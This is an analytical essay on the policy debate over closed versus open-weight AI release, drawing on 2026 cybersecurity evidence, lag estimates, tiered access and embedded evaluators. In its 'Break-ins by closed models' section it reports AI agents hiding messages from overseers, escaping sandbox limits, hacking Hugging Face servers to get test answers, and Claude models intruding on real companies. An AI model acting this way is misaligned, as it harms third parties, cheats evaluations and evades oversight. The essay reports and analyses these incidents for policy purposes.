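The developer of a closed model can give a dangerous capability to defenders first. Banks and software companies might spend a few months using a new model to find and fix their security flaws before anyone else has access to the model. Open release gives attackers and defenders the capability on the same day.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worries that this head start is shrinking. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) contrasts the "controllable frontier" of closed models with a "lawless openly diffused frontier" that is catching up. He cites the UK AI Security Institute's warning that defenders have "a short window to prepare" before attackers can get today's best cyber capabilities without the safeguards.

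antirez draws the opposite conclusion about cybersecurity. In his view, restricted access is itself a danger, because the volunteers who maintain open-source software can't find all their bugs if nobody has admitted them to a special programme. Meanwhile, determined attackers can get into the closed models or train open ones for the purpose. This is a good objection, since the ability to find a flaw is useful both to the person who wants to exploit it and to the person who wants to repair it. It would have less force if closed developers gave small software projects access as readily as they give it to large companies.

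According to Amodei, the July letter makes the more general claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, for example, he fears that a capable model might quickly help somebody turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. A programmer can sometimes repair software in an afternoon, but a vaccine has to be developed, manufactured and distributed.

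The evidence only partly supports this argument. Late defence would be most disastrous in biology, but the laboratory trial found no clear benefit to novices. The models' ability is much better established in cybersecurity, but that is also where wide access helps defenders most. How much someone worries about proliferation therefore depends heavily on whether they expect models to become as useful in a laboratory as they already are on a computer.

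### Irreversibility

"Open-weight AI models come with no undo button," according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). People can copy the weights indefinitely, and a licence does little to restrain them. For example, Meta's licence forbade military use of its models, but people in China allegedly used them for military purposes.

The developer of a closed model can correct a fault for every user, even after release. In late October 2026, SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's latest model, with its outer filters switched off. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) says that this version rarely refused requests about evading screening, a check meant to prevent biological misuse. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied a new version that refused every such request, and it released the model publicly on 17 November.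 An open developer could have made the same repair before release. But if SecureBio had found the fault a week after release, OpenAI could still have replaced the model for everyone, while anyone who wanted to exploit the fault in an open model could have kept the old copy.

Suppose that releasing a model openly brings a benefit of 10 but has a 2% chance of also causing some harm, H. Releasing it now is then worth 10 − 0.02H on average. The developer could instead keep the model closed until it knows for certain whether the model is harmful. The delay reduces the benefit by 1, so a safe model brings 9 when it is released, while a harmful one stays closed and brings nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 0.98 × 9, or 8.82, on average, whatever the size of H.

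If the harm, H, is 200, releasing now is worth 6 and the developer should wait. If H is 40, releasing now is worth 9.2, slightly more than waiting. The two choices are equally good when H is 59. A small chance of harm can therefore justify a delay only if the harm would be several times larger than the benefit.

These numbers are invented, and the result depends on two assumptions. The first is that the developer learns something by waiting. If it doesn't, it faces the same gamble later for a smaller benefit, which is worth only 5 when H is 200. The second is that nobody else releases an equally capable model in the meantime. If a competitor does, the harm may happen anyway, and the delay will have achieved little. This second assumption looks weak when several companies in different countries publish strong models. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that by mid-2025 there had been no widespread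 catastrophic misuse of open models, but they don't take this as evidence of safety, because the models keep getting more capable.

The calculation also depends on closed models staying closed. antirez points out that even the largest model is only a few terabytes of data, so a single employee with bad intentions could leak it. He considers leaks a bigger danger than releases, partly because developers test open models before publishing them and partly because similarly capable closed models have usually been available for some time by then. The last point is sensible, since some of the waiting has often already happened. The risk of leaks is a weaker reason for openness, because a leak might not happen, whereas publishing the weights is certain to make them available. A company that fears leaks can also improve its security.

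### Who gets to decide

antirez's deepest objection is about power. He believes that AI could be extremely dangerous, but he sees the main danger in a few chief executives making hard choices for humanity "without the required background and legitimacy". If only they hold the best models, they also decide who may use them and on what terms. Annunziata's argument about sovereignty has more force here than his scattered remarks about safety do, because a country that relies on a closed foreign model can lose it through somebody else's decision.

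A loss of this kind can change the result of the calculation. If the loss from keeping the model closed is 4 instead of 1, because whole countries go without it or a few firms gain too much power, then waiting is worth 0.98 × 6, or 5.88. That is slightly less than the value of releasing the model at once, even when H is 200. In his post, Amodei writes at length about the power of authoritarian governments but much less about the power of companies like his own. Mandatory tests run by somebody independent would limit that power somewhat.

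### Tiered release

Tiered release means opening each model only as far as its developer can show is safe, rather than applying one rule to all models. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan and colleagues propose that government safety institutes and experts in fields such as biosecurity develop tests for specific threats and set thresholds. Most models would fall below the thresholds, and anyone could download them. If a model was above them but valuable to science, only verified researchers might get the weights, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank restrict who can use their records. Other people could experiment with the model in a closed environment without receiving the weights. A model could move to a more open tier as safeguards improved.

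Amodei's proposal has much in common with this. He wants the answer to whether open models are riskier to "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance", and he supports exempting less capable models from mandatory tests. antirez also wants common rules, but he would have an international body of experts judge whether a model is safe, because he doesn't trust a single company to do it. So they disagree partly about who should run the tests.

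One objection to tiers is that the thresholds would have to apply almost everywhere, since they protect nobody if one developer holds a model back and another publishes its equal. Amodei accepts that effective testing would need to include China, and thinks this may be possible for biological weapons because preventing them is in China's interest too. Verified access is also fragile. Once a hundred laboratories hold the weights, one careless or dishonest person can release them to everyone, which is antirez's point about leaks, on a larger scale.

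Özcan and colleagues raise the fairness objection themselves, asking whether some models will eventually become too capable for any safe tier, leaving most of the world without them. They answer that this may be the safest course. Someone in a country without its own AI industry could reasonably reply that most of the people making that judgement would keep their own access.

Tiers could also make it harder to check the safeguards they depend on. Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the University of Waterloo researchers who defeated the safeguards of all 21 models, still calls open-weight models "essential to AI research and accountability". Her team could run its tests because it could download the models. Under a tiered system, researchers like her would first have to persuade someone to give them access, and a developer whose model had weak safeguards would have a reason to refuse.

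## Where the two sides disagree, and what the evidence shows

### Restricted access and defenders

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws at a level few human experts could match. It didn't release the model to the public. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

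Rob Thomas, who runs IBM's software business, replied two days later in *Open Source, After Mythos* (Thomas, 2026). He called restricted access "an understandable instinct" but argued that once other systems depend on a technology, security "improves more often through scrutiny than through concealment". He wrote that no single company can anticipate every failure or attack, so more people should be able to inspect, challenge and improve powerful models. He granted that open source does not eliminate risk. Like Annunziata, he expects profits to move to the layers above the models.

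Thomas's argument confuses scrutiny of the model with scrutiny of other software. People who inspected Mythos might find faults in Mythos, but the urgent flaws are in browsers and operating systems. Defenders need to use the model to find those flaws, but they don't need its weights. His argument therefore supports wide access more directly than open release.

Some of Anthropic's partners used their head start well. Anthropic reported in May that the latest release from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, included over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Open-source projects fared much worse, although Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of them itself. In an early count, The Next Web listed 1,094 confirmed serious flaws and only 97 patches. By November, Anthropic had marked 217 AI-found flaws as fixed in its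 public ledger and listed 4,866 more that it had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

About 4% of the flaws have been fixed, but that figure is shaky. It comes from a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which found many discrepancies in the ledger and noted that the ledger covered only a small fraction of what Anthropic had found. Still, repair is clearly the bottleneck. This hurts Anthropic's case, because a head start does little for a volunteer who can't keep up with the reports. It doesn't help Thomas much either, since wider access would have sent those volunteers more reports while letting attackers search for the same flaws. He could answer that wider access would also bring in more people to write patches, but there is little evidence on that either way.

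Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that attackers have so far exploited about 1.4% of recorded flaws, a share that has stayed steady. But the number of recorded flaws passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the total for all of 2025, so the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled, from under 700 to about 1,400. These figures don't show which flaws attackers found with AI, or whether they used open or closed models.

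A result from October complicates Thomas's case for visibility by showing how it can help attackers. Firefox is open source, so its developers publish a fix in the code before the update reaches users, and anyone can study the fix to work out the flaw. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned such fixes into working one-click attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Open code may still be safer in the long run, but its developers now have much less time to get a published fix onto users' computers before attackers can exploit the flaw.

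Restricting access to Mythos didn't fully work either. A few unauthorised people got into it through a supplier's systems on the day Anthropic announced it, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in VPN Central's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment*. Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating. But if these people reached only the service and not the weights, Anthropic could shut them out again.

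### How much time closure buys

Anthropic expected the head start to be short. Security Affairs quotes it as saying that many companies would soon have models as capable as Mythos, and that nobody, including Anthropic, yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent their misuse.

In his 2024 slides, Annunziata rejected the prediction that open models would lag behind proprietary ones. He was wrong at the time. In December 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model, the gap reached almost ten months on the general index kept by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company. It has since shrunk to between 2 and 3.5 months, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a tracker that covers releases up to mid-2026. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) also used Artificial Analysis scores and put the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1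 Pro, about three months behind the best public closed models. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. Open models therefore do lag, but the gap is small enough that many businesses may not care.

Open models lag further behind the frontier in cybersecurity, where the lag matters most for safety. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a British government assessment from July 2026, put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI estimated 6 to 7 months.

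The choice of test explains part of the difference between these estimates. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public and 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions are private. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or train on its questions by accident, so the longer lag on private tests is probably closer to the gap on unfamiliar work.

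The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. The same analysis found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, only a month after the Artificial Analysis tracker shows it at its widest. Both can be right, because DeepSeek released a much stronger model, R1, that January. A single release can close most of the gap, which then grows by a month every month until the next one. Averages smooth out these swings. Epoch AI reported in May that open models had trailed by an average of four months since January on its own general index, compared with three months in its earlier estimate.

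These figures compare open models only with closed ones that outsiders can test. The leading companies also have stronger models that they haven't released, so the gap between the best model anyone can download and the best one that exists is larger than the figures show.

A short lag between closed and open models gives maintainers time to fix some flaws, but far fewer than a long one would. Suppose a new closed model reveals 1,000 serious flaws and maintainers fix 100 a month. If an equally capable open model arrives ten months later, all of them have been fixed. If it arrives after three months, only 300 have been fixed and attackers can exploit the other 700. If the developer had published the closed model's weights on the first day, attackers would have had all 1,000 to work with. The Glasswing ledger suggests that real maintainers are slower than this.

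A short lag is just as much a problem for people who argue that releasing open models adds little risk, since they can't easily claim both that open models keep up with closed ones and that they are too weak to worry about. When open models were far behind, a release gave attackers little beyond what defenders had already had a year to prepare for. A model that trails by three months gives attackers nearly the best capability available, without the refusals and monitoring of a closed service. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the best closed models on cyber and biology tasks, but refused none of the dangerous ones that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. The release may still add little risk compared with the open model that came out the month before, but critics of the marginal-risk argument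 object that this baseline keeps moving.

### Break-ins by closed models

Events in the summer of 2026 further supported the half of Annunziata's "No" that concerns closed models. In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Most of the trouble came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. It ran as many separate agents, each supposed to work on its own task without internet access.

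OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got round both limits. They could install software through an internal server, so they left notes for each other in its files and later in its directory names. They also exploited flaws in the server to make it send requests to the internet for them. Similar behaviour had begun during training in May, and an internal team had noticed some of it. In early July the security team rebuilt the server after an outage. This happened to wipe the notes, but the team's leaders didn't understand what the agents had been doing, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

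Two days later an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face that users had exposed online. The agents used these and previously unknown flaws to run commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They wanted the answers to their test, which had 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most agents already had the answer they needed, so the break-in didn't raise their scores, but they believed the grader would ask for more. One agent reasoned that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized".

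Hugging Face caught the intruder and announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the attack until 20 July, about a week after it happened, as Fortune (2026) pointed out.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The two organisations that Anthropic was able to reach had not noticed the intrusions. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

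The three models behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data, and continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran in about an hour. It had considered that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then reasoned its way back to the belief that it was in a simulation. A newer research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That is fair for the open connection, but less so for Opus 4.7, which had enough information to stop.

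Both companies say the safeguards on their public products would have caught or blocked this behaviour. That may be true, but it also means a closed model can be at its most dangerous before anyone outside the company knows it exists. Keeping the weights secret prevents other people from taking the model, but the model can still gain access to their computers.

None of this makes open models safe. OpenAI could quarantine the weights of its research model, which would have been impossible after an open release. A developer of open models would also need to run dangerous tests before release, with the same risk that the test environment is badly sealed. OpenAI expects open-source models to reach comparable capabilities soon.

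Hugging Face's response to the attack is better evidence for openness. Its security team had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and first tried closed models through commercial services. The services blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Because the model ran locally, this analysis didn't send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

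Hugging Face hosts open models, so it had an interest in publicising the episode, but it only advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own hardware. It said that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". OpenAI afterwards admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which lets vetted defenders use its models for security work. A closed developer can therefore fix the lockout, but it has to identify the right defenders before an attack. Hugging Face wasn't admitted in time, even though it is one of the best-known companies in AI.

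### Scrutiny without release

Thomas and Annunziata both want outsiders to be able to examine AI. Developers of closed models have begun to offer another way to do this, by inviting a few evaluators inside. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, would have access much like an employee's. The company said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices and that the company can't veto what they publish. But it can require them to redact some sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

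In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR had the right to disclose the removals, and it published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing, which is better than having only the company's assurance, but they still have to trust METR's reasoning without being able to check it.

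OpenAI followed in November with four outside groups, on narrower terms. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, is sending six people for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study how models work internally, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

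Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

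Despite these limits, evaluators inside a company can see things that open weights would not reveal. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The agents learned to cheat and communicate secretly during the training of a model that OpenAI never planned to release, so outsiders would not have seen this even if OpenAI had published the weights of every product it sells.

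Published weights still allow wider scrutiny and repeatable tests. Six people at Anthropic can share a blind spot, and nobody can rerun an assessment whose evidence is secret. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said of the METR arrangement that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. The company being assessed also chooses its evaluators. Fortune reported that after the July break-in, OpenAI asked METR and another research group, Redwood Research, for an independent analysis, but only of the events between 7 and 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May.

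Outside scrutiny doesn't require release, although release makes one kind much easier. IBM does much the same as Anthropic when it lets an outside auditor see Granite training data that it can't publish. An open developer could get both kinds of scrutiny by also letting evaluators watch its training runs.

### The policy debate in the United States

The letter urging the Trump administration not to restrict open models came out in July, the same month as the break-in at Hugging Face. IBM has joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, a different body from the one Annunziata chairs.

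Judging by the events of 2026, a simple restriction on open models would weaken some defenders without taking much away from attackers. If the government had barred American companies from using Chinese open models, Hugging Face would have lost the tool it used to investigate the attack, while criminals would have ignored the rule. If it barred American developers from publishing their weights, people could still download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about three months ahead of the best American open model.

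Requiring tests before release, as Amodei proposes, avoids both problems if enough countries take part. So far the United States has something closer to a promise, which binds only the companies that make it. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, including Anthropic, pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI presents its November programme as part of its commitments under the Accord.
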